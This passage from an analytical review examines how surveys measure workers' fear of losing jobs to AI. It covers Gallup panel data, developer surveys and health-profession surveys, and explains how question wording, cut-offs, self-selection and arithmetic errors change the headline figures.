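The difference in fear between people who use AI every day and those who don't might come from their occupations or temperaments. Makridis could partly rule this out because the panel surveys the same workers repeatedly. If a paralegal hardly used AI in 2024 and used it daily by 2026, he could compare her answers from the two years. Anything about her that stayed the same, such as an anxious disposition or a law firm job, couldn't explain a change in her answer. He also allowed for trends over time in each industry and occupation. Frequent users were about 3 to 12.9 percentage points more likely to call job loss very or somewhat likely, depending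 on what else he held constant. The difference was 6 points in one of his strictest models.

Comparing workers with themselves doesn't rule out causes that change over time. Using a chatbot may make the paralegal fear for her job by showing her that it can do her work. She may instead have started using it because she already feared for her job and wanted to be useful. Or her firm may have raised both her use and her fear by announcing in the same month that it was introducing AI and cutting staff. All three would produce the same link between use and fear in the panel. To tell them apart, an employer would have to give the tools to randomly chosen teams first and ask all the teams the same question before and after.

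Even if using AI makes workers fear for their jobs, its spread explains only part of the recent rise in that fear. Using data from the panel's more than 30,000 employees, Makridis found in *The Organizational Transmission of AI* that the share of frequent users grew from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. If each new frequent user became 6 points more likely to expect job loss, that increase of about 17 points would add roughly one point to the national figure. If the effect were 12.9 points, it would add about two. The national figure varied by five points in those years, so other things were also changing workers' minds.

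Workers in occupations where AI could do more of the work were more likely to expect to lose their jobs. Makridis measured this exposure to AI with estimates by Eloundou and others of how many of an occupation's tasks a generative model can do at least as well as a person. The gap between more and less exposed workers began to widen in the first quarter of 2026. This exposure result is the closest the panel comes to a finding on professionals, since chatbots mostly do writing, analysis and coding. But workers with equally exposed jobs often gave different answers, and Makridis attributes much of the difference to how their employers treated them.

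Two of the workers' ratings mattered most, whether their organisation cared about their wellbeing and whether they felt respected at work. Workers who strongly agreed with either were about six or seven points less likely to expect to lose their job to technology. Makridis also combined workplace practices into a single score. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between workers, had 13% to 24% lower odds of reporting a greater risk. Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance that it doesn't happen, so if one worker has an 18% chance of seeing a threat, a worker scoring one standard deviation higher would have a chance of about 14% to 16%.

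Good treatment mattered mainly for frequent users, and made little difference to how many infrequent users expected to lose their job. The extra fear that went with frequent AI use was 6.8 points smaller among workers who gave the top rating for respect than among the rest. For wellbeing, the reduction was 11.1 points according to Makridis's Gallup article and up to 9.0 according to his working paper. Either figure is large enough to cancel most or all of the link between AI use and fear in many of his models. He therefore concludes that AI use makes workers more anxious except where management is good.

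That conclusion goes further than the data. Makridis relied on the same workers, in the same survey, for opinions of both their employer and their own prospects. After a round of layoffs, someone may stop believing that the company cares about her and start expecting to lose her job, even if no manager has behaved differently. Comparing her answers over time doesn't solve this, because both opinions changed at once. Workers' expectations may also be accurate. An employer that treats people well may be less inclined to replace them with software, so its employees may feel safer because they are. Gallup sells employee surveys and management training, so the advice that managers can calm workers' fears suits its business. That is a reason to want an experiment, but not to reject the figures.

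When workers thought they were at least somewhat likely to lose their job, they scored 0.20 standard deviations lower on engagement with their work and 0.19 lower on job satisfaction than the same workers did in waves when they did not think so. They also scored 0.18 higher on burnout and were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job. These differences are small, but they might have been larger if the panel had asked about worry, which Jiang and Lavaysse found to be more strongly linked than perceived likelihood to most outcomes.

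Frequent AI users' fears do not match who was losing jobs in the technology industry. People Matters' *Tech and remote workers who don't use AI face triple the layoff*, which draws on the February 2026 survey, put the predicted layoff risk at about 6% for technology employees who used AI at least once a month and about three times as high for those who used it less. Companies may have been laying off people in roles with little use for AI, so the difference does not prove that using it protects anyone. Frequent users could also still be right, because they were judging what technology would do to their jobs over the next five years, while the layoff figures cover cuts made for any reason.

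## Surveys within one occupation: software developers and mathematicians

General polls reach too few members of any one profession to describe it, so researchers usually recruit programmers through the websites they use for work. This can bring in tens of thousands of answers, but only from people who chose to respond.

### Stack Overflow's question about threat

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer technical questions, has surveyed developers every year since 2011. In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 36,000 respondents answered the question "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?" Of these, 15% answered "yes", 21.3% "I'm not sure" and 63.6% "no".

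Like Gallup's panel question, this one is about the respondent's own current job, but it lacks Gallup's time horizon. A developer who feels safe for three years but not for ten could honestly answer yes or no. The word "threat" is also looser than "likelihood" or "worry". One programmer may call a 10% chance of dismissal a threat, while another uses the word only for something she expects to happen. About 14% of respondents were freelancers or otherwise self-employed, with clients rather than a job in the usual sense, and had to decide for themselves what their "current job" was.

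Stack Overflow described the result as slipping confidence, because 68% had answered no in 2024. *A look back before we look forward* (2026), a later article on its own blog, shows the opposite trend. There, the share answering no rises from 57.9% in 2024 to 63.6% in 2025, "not sure" falls from 27.1% to 21.3%, and yes stays at 15.0%. That passage is about people learning to program, but its 2025 figures are identical to those for all respondents. The most likely explanation is that the writer compared learners in 2024 with all respondents in 2025. If so, the share of all respondents answering no did fall, by about four points, and the share among learners in 2024 was about ten points lower than among respondents as a whole.

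Stack Overflow published its next set of results on 6 October 2026. The threat question doesn't appear among the findings on work and AI in either the overview, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), or the article on the highlights, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Stack Overflow may still have asked it, since the survey had 103 questions and both pages present only a selection. The overview reports that 33% of respondents were unhappy at work, up from 28% a year earlier. Fear of AI may have contributed to that, but so may pay, managers or the state of the job market.

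### What "not sure" does to the result

The 15% who answered yes in 2025 are a share of everyone who answered, including the 21.3% who were not sure. Analysts can treat the unsure answers in several ways, and each produces a different headline percentage.

| What the analyst does with the unsure | Share who see a threat |
|---|---|
| Counts them as seeing no threat | 15% |
| Leaves them out | 19% |
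| Assumes that half lean towards yes | 26% |
| Assumes that all lean towards yes | 36% |

The 19% is the 15% who saw a threat divided by the 78.6% who answered yes or no. Leaving out the unsure gives the same result as assuming they would split like everyone else, about one yes to four noes, which is a strong assumption about people who declined to say either. The 36% is an upper limit that would require all of them to lean towards yes. Either way, fewer than half of the respondents saw a threat.

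"Not sure" may cover several kinds of people:

- A developer who has thought hard about it and puts the chance at about even has no other option to choose.
- A developer who has never considered the matter will choose the same answer, and so will one who can't tell what "threat" means or how far ahead to look.
- Somebody without a job may choose it because the question doesn't apply. Students made up 9% of the people who took the survey, and another 6% were unemployed or retired.

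Devographics, which runs several surveys of programmers, asked developers in the summer of 2026 how likely they were to have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. According to Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), 24% of the 5,334 people who answered chose "equally likely/unlikely", the midpoint of a five-point scale. That is close to the 21.3% who were not sure in Stack Overflow's survey, which may be because many of the unsure saw the odds as roughly even. But the two groups answered different questions a year apart, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

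Election pollsters deal with undecided voters by asking which party they lean towards and reporting the leaners separately. If Stack Overflow asked unsure respondents whether they leaned towards yes or no, and let them answer "neither" or "I don't have a job", it could report a much narrower range than 15% to 36%.

The people who skipped the question about AI and their job also complicate the result. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that more than 49,000 developers took part in 2025, so about 13,000 of them did not answer it. The roughly 5,400 who answered yes were 11% of everyone who took part. Students and people who were unemployed or retired could account for a little over half of the missing answers, if all of them skipped the question. The rest may have given up, since Stack Overflow itself calls the survey long.

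### Choosing a risk from a list

In the 2026 State of Web Dev AI survey, a yearly survey of web developers about their use of AI, Sacha Greif asked, "Which of these general AI risks and issues are you most concerned about?" *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026) reports that job loss ranked first. Military use of AI also scored high, and respondents worried about environmental damage.

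The question asks people to compare risks with one another, so the result doesn't show that most web developers expect to lose their jobs. A developer who thinks every risk on the list is remote can still choose the one that concerns her most. People's choices depend on how bad they think each outcome would be as well as how likely they think it is. A developer may be nearly certain that his employer will replace him and still choose military use because he thinks war is worse than redundancy.

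The question is also about "general" risks. A senior engineer who feels secure in her own job may choose job loss because she is thinking of the juniors her company has stopped hiring, call centre workers, or the economy. Pew's and Gallup's results show that people expect losses in jobs at large much more readily than in their own job.

The ranking also depends on the other entries in the list. Suppose that 40 of 100 developers choose job loss, 35 choose military use and 25 choose the environment. If the organisers add "fewer openings for beginners" as a separate entry and 15 people switch to it from job loss, military use moves to the top, even though nobody is less worried about work. Recent news can affect the ranking as well, so the order might be different a few months later. Greif suggested that military use scored well because people filled in the survey while the Pentagon's use of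 AI was in the headlines.

Greif's survey also included the statement "AI tools are a threat to my job security", which is much closer to Stack Overflow's question because it concerns the respondent's own job. Greif added a commenter's point that bosses can dismiss a programmer if they merely believe that AI can do her job. A developer who is sure she writes better code than any chatbot may therefore still feel threatened, and a poll about what AI can do would not detect that fear.

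The career question in Devographics' survey shows what developers expect better than the list does. Of the 5,334 who answered it, 26% thought a forced change of career likely (8% very likely and 18% somewhat likely), and half thought it unlikely. Including those who chose the midpoint raises the 26% to 50%. Devographics reported the more cautious figure, over a quarter.

The question did not mention AI, however, and illness, a weak job market or a move to another country could also force someone out of programming. But a dismissed programmer who finds another programming job hasn't changed careers. So the 26% could be higher or lower than the share who expected to lose their current job to AI.

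### Young mathematicians and a question about change

A survey can also ask whether people's prospects have changed. In a hypothetical survey of 300 mathematics graduate students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after their doctorate), 70% might say their chance of staying in academic mathematics has fallen over the past two months.

Stack Overflow's question about threats to a "current job" would not work well for these people. A postdoc's contract ends after two or three years whatever AI can do, so AI hardly threatens that job. It could, however, threaten her chances of getting later ones. Asking about the chance of staying in the field fits better, but this also counts people who would leave by choice, for instance because they no longer enjoy mathematics when a program does the interesting part.

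The invented 70% is more than four times Stack Overflow's 15%, but the two are hard to compare, mostly because of the word "fallen". A question about change measures whether people's chances have risen or fallen, while a question about threat or likelihood measures how high those chances are. The table gives four invented mathematicians as examples.

| | Chance of staying, two months ago | Chance of staying, now | "Has your chance fallen?" | More likely than not to leave? |
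|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 80% | Yes | No |
| Ben | 80% | 75% | Yes | No |
| Chloe | 60% | 55% | Yes | No |
| Dev | 20% | 20% | No | Yes |

Three of the four (75%) report that their chance of staying has fallen. The only one who expects to leave reports no change. The average chance of staying across all four dropped by five points, from 62.5% to 57.5%. A survey that asked only if the chance had fallen would record the same 75% whether the average drop was one point or 40.

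A question about change can therefore produce a large majority very quickly. A single piece of news may reach a whole profession in the same week and lower nearly everyone's estimate of their chances a little, and every small reduction counts as a full "yes". If nothing new happened in the next two months, hardly anyone might report a further fall in a repeat survey, even though nearly everyone's estimate would still be lower than at the start. The rounds have to be read together, because a low figure in one doesn't cancel the fall recorded in the one before.

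Respondents must also remember what they used to think. Few doctoral students will recall a percentage, so many will infer the change from how they feel now. Someone who is gloomy in September may conclude that she was more hopeful in July. Researchers can avoid this by asking the same people to estimate their current chance on two dates and subtracting one answer from the other.

Young mathematicians may still face a serious risk. Permanent posts in academic mathematics were scarce long before AI could prove theorems, and a further drop in already poor chances of getting one would be serious. If a representative sample gave a figure of 70%, it would be good evidence that many young mathematicians had become more pessimistic within two months, but it wouldn't show how many of them expected to leave.

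### What self-selection does to these surveys

Anybody who writes code can take part in Stack Overflow's survey. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) asked readers to share the survey as widely as possible. Most people hear of it through Stack Overflow's own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), so frequent users of the site are more likely to see it.

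The size of the resulting error depends on two things. If a fraction *f* of a profession answers, and the share who see a threat is *r* among those who answer and *n* among those who don't, then

$$\text{error} = r - \text{true share} = (1 - f)(r - n)$$

If the world has 20 million developers, the 36,000 who answered in 2025 are about 0.2% of them, and the first bracket is almost exactly 1. If 25% of the others would have said yes, the survey's 15% is wrong by ten points. Yet the margin-of-error formula gives ±0.4 points for 36,000 people. Having more volunteers makes the figure steadier, but brings it closer to the truth only if the volunteers are like everyone else.

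How well Stack Overflow's respondents represent other developers depends on why they took part. Most of the survey's questions are about programming languages, tools and pay, so few developers are likely to have filled it in because they were afraid of AI. The site's changing audience is a more plausible problem. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions, and 70% of those who were asked where they look for answers said they ask an AI. Developers who have stopped visiting altogether are less likely to see the survey, and they may be among the heaviest users of AI. The survey understates the threat developers feel if these missing developers are more fearful than others, as frequent users were in Makridis's analysis of Gallup's panel, and overstates it if they are mostly enthusiastic about AI.

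beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) reproduces the organisers' caution that developers who already use AI and care about it were probably more likely to respond. On average, the 7,258 respondents had AI write more than half of their code, up from 28% the year before. This selection may have moved job loss up or down the list, since people who care about AI include both its admirers and those who fear it most.

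A small open survey of one profession can carry an even greater risk. Suppose the 300 mathematicians in the invented example had volunteered after the researchers wrote to 3,000 people and told them the survey was about AI. Those who felt that AI had just changed their prospects would have had an obvious reason to reply. A random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about ±5 points around 70%, but self-selection could easily cause a larger error. If only 40% of the 2,700 who didn't reply had become more pessimistic, the true share among all 3,000 would be 43%.

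JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, weights the answers to its own yearly survey, which had 24,534 respondents in 2025 (*State of Developer Ecosystem Report*, 2025). Weighting can correct for having too many respondents from one country or too few students if the true proportions are known, but it can't correct for differences in attitude between respondents and other developers.

Some comparisons are more reliable than the percentages themselves, including those between two answers from the same people. Stack Overflow also asked developers in 2025 about changes of role, and 2% had moved to a new one involuntarily in the past year, for any reason. Several times as many of these developers saw AI as a threat. The comparison is still imperfect, because developers who lost their jobs and didn't find new ones may have stopped visiting the site.

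Comparing one survey's results across years is safer than comparing different surveys, as long as the same kinds of people keep answering. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people managers among Stack Overflow's respondents rose from 13% to 15%, which the company attributed to more experienced developers taking part. The share answering no to the threat question fell from 68% to 64%, and if experienced developers feel safer, it would have fallen further with an unchanged mix of respondents. The 2025 and 2026 results are harder to compare. The number of respondents dropped from about 49,000 to 30,903, and Stack Overflow reworded some questions, including the one about trust in AI. It also stopped asking people whether they were developers by profession, so analysts now have to identify professionals by whether writing code is a main part of their job. Even if the 2026 threat question has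 exactly the same wording as in 2025, analysts should first compare respondents with similar jobs, countries and experience, which they can do because Stack Overflow publishes individual answers without names.

Comparisons between different surveys are the weakest. In 2025, 15% of Stack Overflow's respondents saw AI as a threat to their job, and 15% of the US employees in Gallup's panel thought they were likely to lose theirs to AI or other technology within five years. The match is probably an accident, and it doesn't show that programmers are no more fearful than anyone else. Gallup drew its panel at random from one country, offered graded answers and set a five-year limit. Stack Overflow's respondents chose to take part and could say that they were not sure, and fewer than one in six were in the United States. Either figure could have been several points higher or lower under the other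 survey's method.

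## Agreement and concern scales in the health professions

Researchers in medicine and pharmacy often survey their own colleagues about AI, usually by sending a link round a professional association. The samples are small and, like Stack Overflow's, self-selected. But many of the researchers publish how many people chose each point on the scale, so readers can see how the headline figure changes when different answers are counted as agreement or concern.

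### Four cut-offs for the same answers

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and scans, have worked with AI longer than most of their colleagues. *Knowledge, Attitudes, Perceptions, and Practices Related to Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Goyal, Sakhi et al., 2024) surveyed members of the Indian Radiology & Imaging Association in June and July 2024. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how concerned they were that AI would take over radiologists' jobs in the next ten years. The last column gives the share who chose each rating or a higher one.

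| Rating | Respondents | Share | This rating or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highly concerned) | 72 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| 4 | 41 | 10.1% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 107 | 26.5% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 77 | 19.1% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 107 | 26.5% | 100% |

Goyal and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5, and reported that "only" 27.9% of the 404 radiologists had considerable concern about losing their jobs. (The exact figure is 28.0%, because they added two rounded percentages.) Counting ratings of 3 as well would raise the figure by 26 points, to more than half, and counting only ratings of 5 would lower it by 10. If the radiologists had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about four points, so the choice of cut-off matters far more than sampling error.

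The choice of cut-off depends on what a 3 means. The midpoint of an agree-disagree scale is neutral, but a scale of concern may run in only one direction, because nobody can be less than unconcerned. If 1 means no concern, then 3 means moderate concern, and the 54.5% is a fair count of radiologists who are at least moderately concerned. Goyal and colleagues instead described radiologists who answered 3 as neutral and those who answered 1 as confident that AI will not replace radiologists, although an answer about worry is not a forecast.

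Many researchers avoid the choice of cut-off by reporting a mean. For the Indian radiologists it is

$$\frac{5 \times 72 + 4 \times 41 + 3 \times 107 + 2 \times 77 + 1 \times 107}{404} = \frac{1106}{404} \approx 2.74$$

The radiologists were divided, although their mean of 2.74, slightly below the middle of the scale, suggests a mildly relaxed profession. More of them chose 5 than 4, and as many chose 1 as chose 3. The mean would also have been 2.74 if 298 had chosen 3 and the other 106 had chosen 2, with nobody highly concerned. Taking a mean treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

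The abstract says that respondents were concerned about losing "their jobs", but the question was about radiologists' jobs in general. That may explain why radiologists over 50 in India were relatively more concerned than their younger colleagues, whereas Gallup found that younger workers worried more than older ones that technology would make their own jobs obsolete. Radiologists near retirement have little to fear for themselves but may still worry about the future of their specialty. A third of the respondents were residents, doctors still training as radiologists, with most of their careers ahead of them.

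Goyal and colleagues sent the survey link by email and posted it in WhatsApp and Telegram groups. They received fewer answers than they had hoped and reported no response rate. They thought radiologists with little interest in AI might have ignored the invitation.

They also described two larger surveys of radiologists, both published in 2021, before ChatGPT. In one, 38% of an international sample of 1,041 radiologists and residents feared replacement. In the other, 88.9% of 1,032 Italian radiologists were not concerned about losing their jobs, so at most 11% were. National differences may explain some of the variation between 11%, 28% and 38%. But the Indian figure can be anywhere from 18% to 54% depending on the cut-off, so these percentages alone are not enough to rank the three groups by fear.

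### Worrying about a job and expecting AI to take its tasks

Learning specialists at medical schools teach students how to study, plan their time and prepare for licensing exams, services that chatbots also offer. For *Medical Education Learning Specialists in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Hu, Wallace and Boateng (2025) sent a survey in October 2024 to a professional group with 900 members in the United States, and 61 answered. Respondents rated whether AI in medical education "makes me worried about the future security of my job" and, separately, whether "AI will replace many tasks currently performed by medical education learning specialists".

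| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about my job | 2 | 7 | 5 | 33 | 14 |
| AI will replace many tasks | 1 | 3 | 9 | 38 | 10 |

Nine people (15%) agreed that they were worried about their jobs, but only four (7%) agreed that AI would replace many of the tasks, so at least five were worried without agreeing that it would. This is reasonable, since a dean may cut the post simply because he believes that students can ask ChatGPT.

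Five people are too few to establish a difference, though. The evidence for one is strongest if all four who expected AI to replace many tasks were also among the nine who were worried. Even then, if each of the other five had been equally likely to agree with only one statement or only the other, all five would have agreed with the same one about 1 time in 16.

The means barely show the difference. Hu and colleagues scored the answers so that a higher number meant less concern, and got means of 3.82 for worry and 3.87 for tasks. More people agreed that they were worried, but more also strongly disagreed, and the two extremes nearly cancelled out. The 3.82 can't be compared directly with the Indian radiologists' 2.74, because on the radiologists' scale a higher number meant more worry. Reversed to match, the learning specialists' mean is 2.18, which is lower than the radiologists'.

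The response rate was 6.8%, with 61 members answering and 839 not. The share of the whole group who were worried could therefore be anywhere from 1%, if none of the members who didn't answer were worried, to 94%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 61 answers aren't enough to narrow the range reliably. Members who were active in the group may have been more likely to take part, because Hu and colleagues collected the answers in the weeks before its annual conference, where they presented the results.

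In *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Care*, 100 doctors in Saudi Arabia, 34 of them psychiatrists and the rest family physicians, judged how likely AI was to replace each of ten psychiatric tasks. For clinical documentation, 79% thought replacement likely, compared with between 8% and 30% for detecting suicidal or homicidal thoughts. Asked about their roles as a whole, 45% expected slight changes and 43% substantial ones. A psychiatrist who would gladly hand over her paperwork could think AI likely to replace that task and feel more secure in her job, because she would have more time for patients. Counting the tasks doctors consider replaceable is therefore a poor substitute for asking whether they fear losing their jobs.

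These results are another example of how little can be learned from a mean. The shares for suicidal or homicidal thoughts ranged from 8% to 30%, but the means were all between 2.73 and 2.82.

### What students are asked to judge

Many health surveys rely on students because they are easy to recruit. In the summer of 2024, Alhassan, Issahaku and colleagues (2026, *Awareness and attitudes regarding artificial intelligence in medical imaging*) surveyed 296 students at the five public universities in Ghana that train radiographers and sonographers, who take X-rays and ultrasound images. Asked whether AI threatens job security, 53.4% answered yes, 34.8% no and 11.8% not sure.

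The statement doesn't specify whose job security is meant, so the result doesn't show that more than half of the students feared for their own careers.

The same students also rated the statement "AI integration would someday displace you as a radiographer", and 38.2% agreed, 45.9% disagreed and 15.9% were neutral. The share who agreed was 15 points lower than the share who saw a threat to job security in general, so at least 45 students saw a general threat without agreeing that AI would displace them. Pew and Gallup found the same kind of gap, but they usually asked the two questions of different people in different months. The students in Ghana answered both in one sitting, so differences in who took part can't explain the gap.

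Even so, other things changed along with the referent. "Displace" is a stronger word than "threat", and the answer options went from yes, no and not sure to agree, disagree and neutral. Sixty of the students were specialising in sonography, so "you as a radiographer" did not describe them. Alhassan and colleagues reported that 38.2% thought AI could eventually displace radiographers. This wording drops the "you" and presents students' answers about themselves as answers about the profession.

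Unlike working professionals, students have no job to lose, so their answers concern jobs they hope to get. Three-quarters of the Ghanaian students were aged 18 to 24, and for them "someday" could cover 40 years, while a radiographer of 55 would be thinking of ten. Students have also seen less of the work. A practising radiographer spends much of the day positioning patients who are in pain, frightened or unable to stand, and knows how much of this an image-reading program could take over. A second-year student may know the program mainly from lectures and the news. On the other hand, the young people most afraid of AI may have chosen a different degree, which would make the remaining students less fearful than their age group.

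Alhassan and colleagues interpret their results more cautiously than most. They note that their 296 respondents were 28% of all eligible students, but that this is not a response rate because nobody knows how many students saw the link in the class WhatsApp groups. They also interpret "agree" as accepting a statement the researchers wrote, not as a worry the students raised themselves.

In May and June 2023, Cherrez-Ojeda, Gallardo-Bastidas and colleagues surveyed 2,661 health students in Latin America about ChatGPT, most of them in dentistry or medicine (*Understanding Health Care Students' Perceptions, Beliefs, and Attitudes Toward AI-Powered Language Models*, 2024). About 43% had never heard of ChatGPT. The others rated several statements from 1 to 5, including "I think my job could be replaced in the future because of AI".

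The published result for this statement is a median of 3, meaning that 3 was the middle answer when the students' answers were put in order. A median of 3 is possible whether no students agreed or almost half did. The quartiles, the answers a quarter and three-quarters of the way through that order, were 1.5 and 4.5. Taken at face value, they mean that about a quarter of the students chose 1 and another quarter chose 5, so opinion was sharply divided. The percentage of students choosing each of the five answers would have shown this directly.

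Cherrez-Ojeda and colleagues then combined the statement with two others into a score for "perceived risk". One of the two added statements was that ChatGPT or similar technology would play an even more important role in the respondent's job, which respondents might hope for as well as fear. Students with higher risk scores were more likely to agree that ChatGPT made their job easier, perhaps because enthusiasts who expected to rely on it would have scored high without being afraid.

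### Surveys that name chatbots

Many surveys since 2023 have asked health workers about ChatGPT, but several did not ask about jobs. For the *CHAT-RT study*, Konnerth, Altay-Langguth and colleagues (2025) sent 40 questions about ChatGPT to all 1,213 members of the German Society of Radiation Oncology, who treat cancer with radiation in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Of these, 159 (13%) completed the survey. Respondents rated a set of statements on four points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. This avoids disagreement over how to interpret a midpoint, but people without an opinion must lean one way or skip the question.

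The concerns that Konnerth and colleagues report do not include job loss. The most common was misinformation (69.2%), followed by dependence on ChatGPT eroding critical thinking and expertise in radiotherapy (57.9%), privacy (57.2%) and ethical problems such as bias (35.8%). The worry about expertise is closest to job insecurity. It resembles qualitative insecurity, since a doctor could keep her job but lose the skill that made it satisfying. However, respondents may have been thinking of their trainees' skills or their patients' safety.

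For *Assessing Pharmacists' Use and Perception of AI Chatbots in Pharmacy Practice*, Li, Sheehan and colleagues (2025) surveyed American pharmacists who supervise students in practice. The survey ran between February and April 2024, and 194 of the 1,877 pharmacists invited gave usable answers. The researchers put 13 statements to all respondents, on matters such as reliability, plagiarism, privacy and becoming too dependent on chatbots. None of the statements was about losing work either. The survey adapted a questionnaire designed to explain why people do or don't use ChatGPT, and fear of job loss may not have seemed relevant to that. The absence of job loss from such results is not evidence that pharmacists are unconcerned about it.

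*Integrating Large Language Models Into UAE Community Pharmacies* (Jarab, Al Meslamani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 528 community pharmacists in the United Arab Emirates, conducted in October and November 2024, about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Of these pharmacists, 71.8% answered yes to the statement "I am worried that LLMs might replace my role as a pharmacist".

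This is the highest figure for any of the health professions described here, probably in part because of how Jarab and colleagues asked the question. Respondents could answer only yes or no, the statement set no time limit, and "might" requires very little certainty. The statement was also one of 12 about possible problems, and people tend to agree with statements put to them, a tendency tested in experiments on agree-disagree wording. But the pharmacists did not agree with everything, since 97.5% said yes to the risk of technical failures and only 8.5% to the risk that the models learn biases from their data.

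On a five-point scale, 56% agreed or strongly agreed that large language models were crucial for advancing their career as a pharmacist. Since 71.8% were worried about replacement, at least 147 people, about 28% of the sample, must have held both views. Jarab and colleagues recruited respondents by visiting pharmacies near their own homes and handing out the survey link, and they reported no response rate.

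Other surveys of pharmacists in the region asked different questions and found less fear. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice in the Middle East*, a review of such surveys, reports that 25.6% of pharmacists in one Saudi study believed AI could eventually replace healthcare professionals. In *Navigating the future*, 95 community pharmacists in the Saudi region of Aseer rated their concern that AI could replace pharmacists' jobs on a five-point agree-disagree scale, and their answers were close to neutral. Only the Emirati statement was about the respondent's own role. Respondents usually see less danger to themselves than to others, which should have made the Emirati figure lower. Either pharmacists in the Emirates really are much more afraid, or the yes-or-no format, the word "worried" or the choice of pharmacies raised the figure enough to outweigh this effect.

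The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,742 licensed psychologists in 2025. Becker's Behavioral Health's *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI* reported that 38% were concerned about job replacement, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share who had never used AI at work fell from 71% to 44%. Fear and use also rose together among the workers in Gallup's panel, but the psychologists' national percentages can't show whether those who started using AI were the ones who became concerned. The article doesn't give the question's wording or say how strong a concern had to be to count. If neither changed between the two years, the 11-point rise is more informative than the 38%. More psychologists were concerned about data breaches (67%) and biased output (63%) than about job replacement.

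Two studies of related professions measured attitudes that could be mistaken for perceived job threat. In *Community Health Nurses' Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada*, 39.6% of the 202 respondents felt uncomfortable with developments in AI, but that discomfort may come from fear for patients as easily as from fear of dismissal. *Investigating psychotherapists' attitudes towards artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* found no significant difference between licensed psychotherapists and engineers in how far they expected stand-alone AI applications to replace psychotherapists in the near future. If psychotherapists underrated the danger to their own profession, they should have given lower estimates than the engineers. The result is only weak evidence against such a bias, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

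### When published percentages don't add up

Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, surveyed 300 members of the public in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. The researchers work in medicine, but the respondents were not a sample of health workers. One item was a statement of "genuine fear that in the near future Artificial Intelligence may replace me" at work. The article reports the answers in both the text and a table.

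| Answer | In the text | In the table |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 65 (21.7%) | 65 (21.7%) |
| Partially agree | 92 (30.7%) | 70 (23.3%) |
| Neutral | 143 (47.7%) | 65 (21.7%) |
| Partially disagree | 123 (41.0%) | 71 (23.7%) |
| Strongly disagree | 55 (18.3%) | 26 (8.7%) |
| Total | 478 (159.4%) | 297 (99.1%) |

Each person could choose only one answer, so the figures in the text cannot be correct. They imply 478 answers from 300 people, and they show majorities both agreeing (52%) and disagreeing (59%) that they feared replacement.

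The table is almost certainly correct. Its counts add up to 297, with three people skipping the item, and the same five numbers appear in a second table that compares anxiety scores between the groups. The first three numbers in the text, 65, 92 and 143, add up to 300 and are the answers to an earlier question about whether respondents had heard of AI such as ChatGPT, so somebody probably copied the wrong rows. In the table, 45% agreed and 32% disagreed.

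A second error, in the number of employed respondents, is more serious because the article gives no way to tell which figure is right. The item is about "my job", so this number matters. One table lists 97 people as employed and 175 as not employed, another reverses these numbers, and the text gives 193 employed. Depending on which figure is right, between a third and two-thirds of the sample had a job that AI could take. The 45% could therefore describe mostly workers, or mostly students and unemployed people imagining a future job.

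Most mistakes are harder to see than a total of 159%, but simple arithmetic catches some of them. Jarab and colleagues' table of respondents includes a share of "901%", plainly a misprint for 90.1%. In the same table, the pharmacists in independent shops add up to the total given for chains, and vice versa, so somebody swapped two rows.

Percentages can also be checked against the number of respondents. Konnerth and colleagues give the share who feared for their critical thinking as 57.9% in one place and 57.6% in another. Of their 159 respondents, 92 people make 57.9% and 91 make 57.2%, so 57.6% is impossible and 57.9% is the credible figure. They also date the fieldwork to spring 2024 in the abstract and spring 2025 in the methods, and chatbots and people's experience of them changed a great deal between those dates. The earlier date fits better, because nearly half of the respondents reported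 a free account with ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI replaced in the summer of 2024.

Hu and colleagues write that six learning specialists thought AI would replace the tasks they perform, but their table shows four. Four is correct, because the counts in the table give the published mean of 3.87. If two of the people listed as neutral or in disagreement had agreed instead, the mean would have been 3.84 or lower.

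## Asking workers for a percentage chance of job loss

When workers estimate their percentage chance of losing their job, researchers can later check the estimates against actual job losses. Suppose 1,000 workers each put their chance of losing their job within two years at 20%. If the estimates are accurate, about 200 of them should lose their jobs in that time. Researchers can't check a radiologist's rating of her concern as 3 out of 5 this way. Economists call these percentage estimates subjective probabilities and have used them to measure job insecurity since the 1990s. In 2025, four researchers began using them to ask American workers about generative AI.

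### Why economists want a number

One worker may say "fairly likely" to mean a 30% chance and another to mean 70%, and a pollster who counts their answers together can't tell them apart. Dominitz and Manski (1996) raised this objection to standard poll questions in *Perceptions of Economic Insecurity*. They added that a few answer categories can't show much detail. A worker whose estimate rises from 5% to 15% may choose "not too likely" both times. They also criticised questions that mix how probable a misfortune is with how upsetting it is, as polls about fear of crime often do. Their own question asked employed Americans for the "percent chance" of losing their job within 12 months.

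Percentages can also be used in calculations, unlike answers such as "not too likely." If a worker thinks that each of her 20 colleagues has a 5% chance of losing their job, and that the losses are independent, her estimates imply a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, that at least one of them will.

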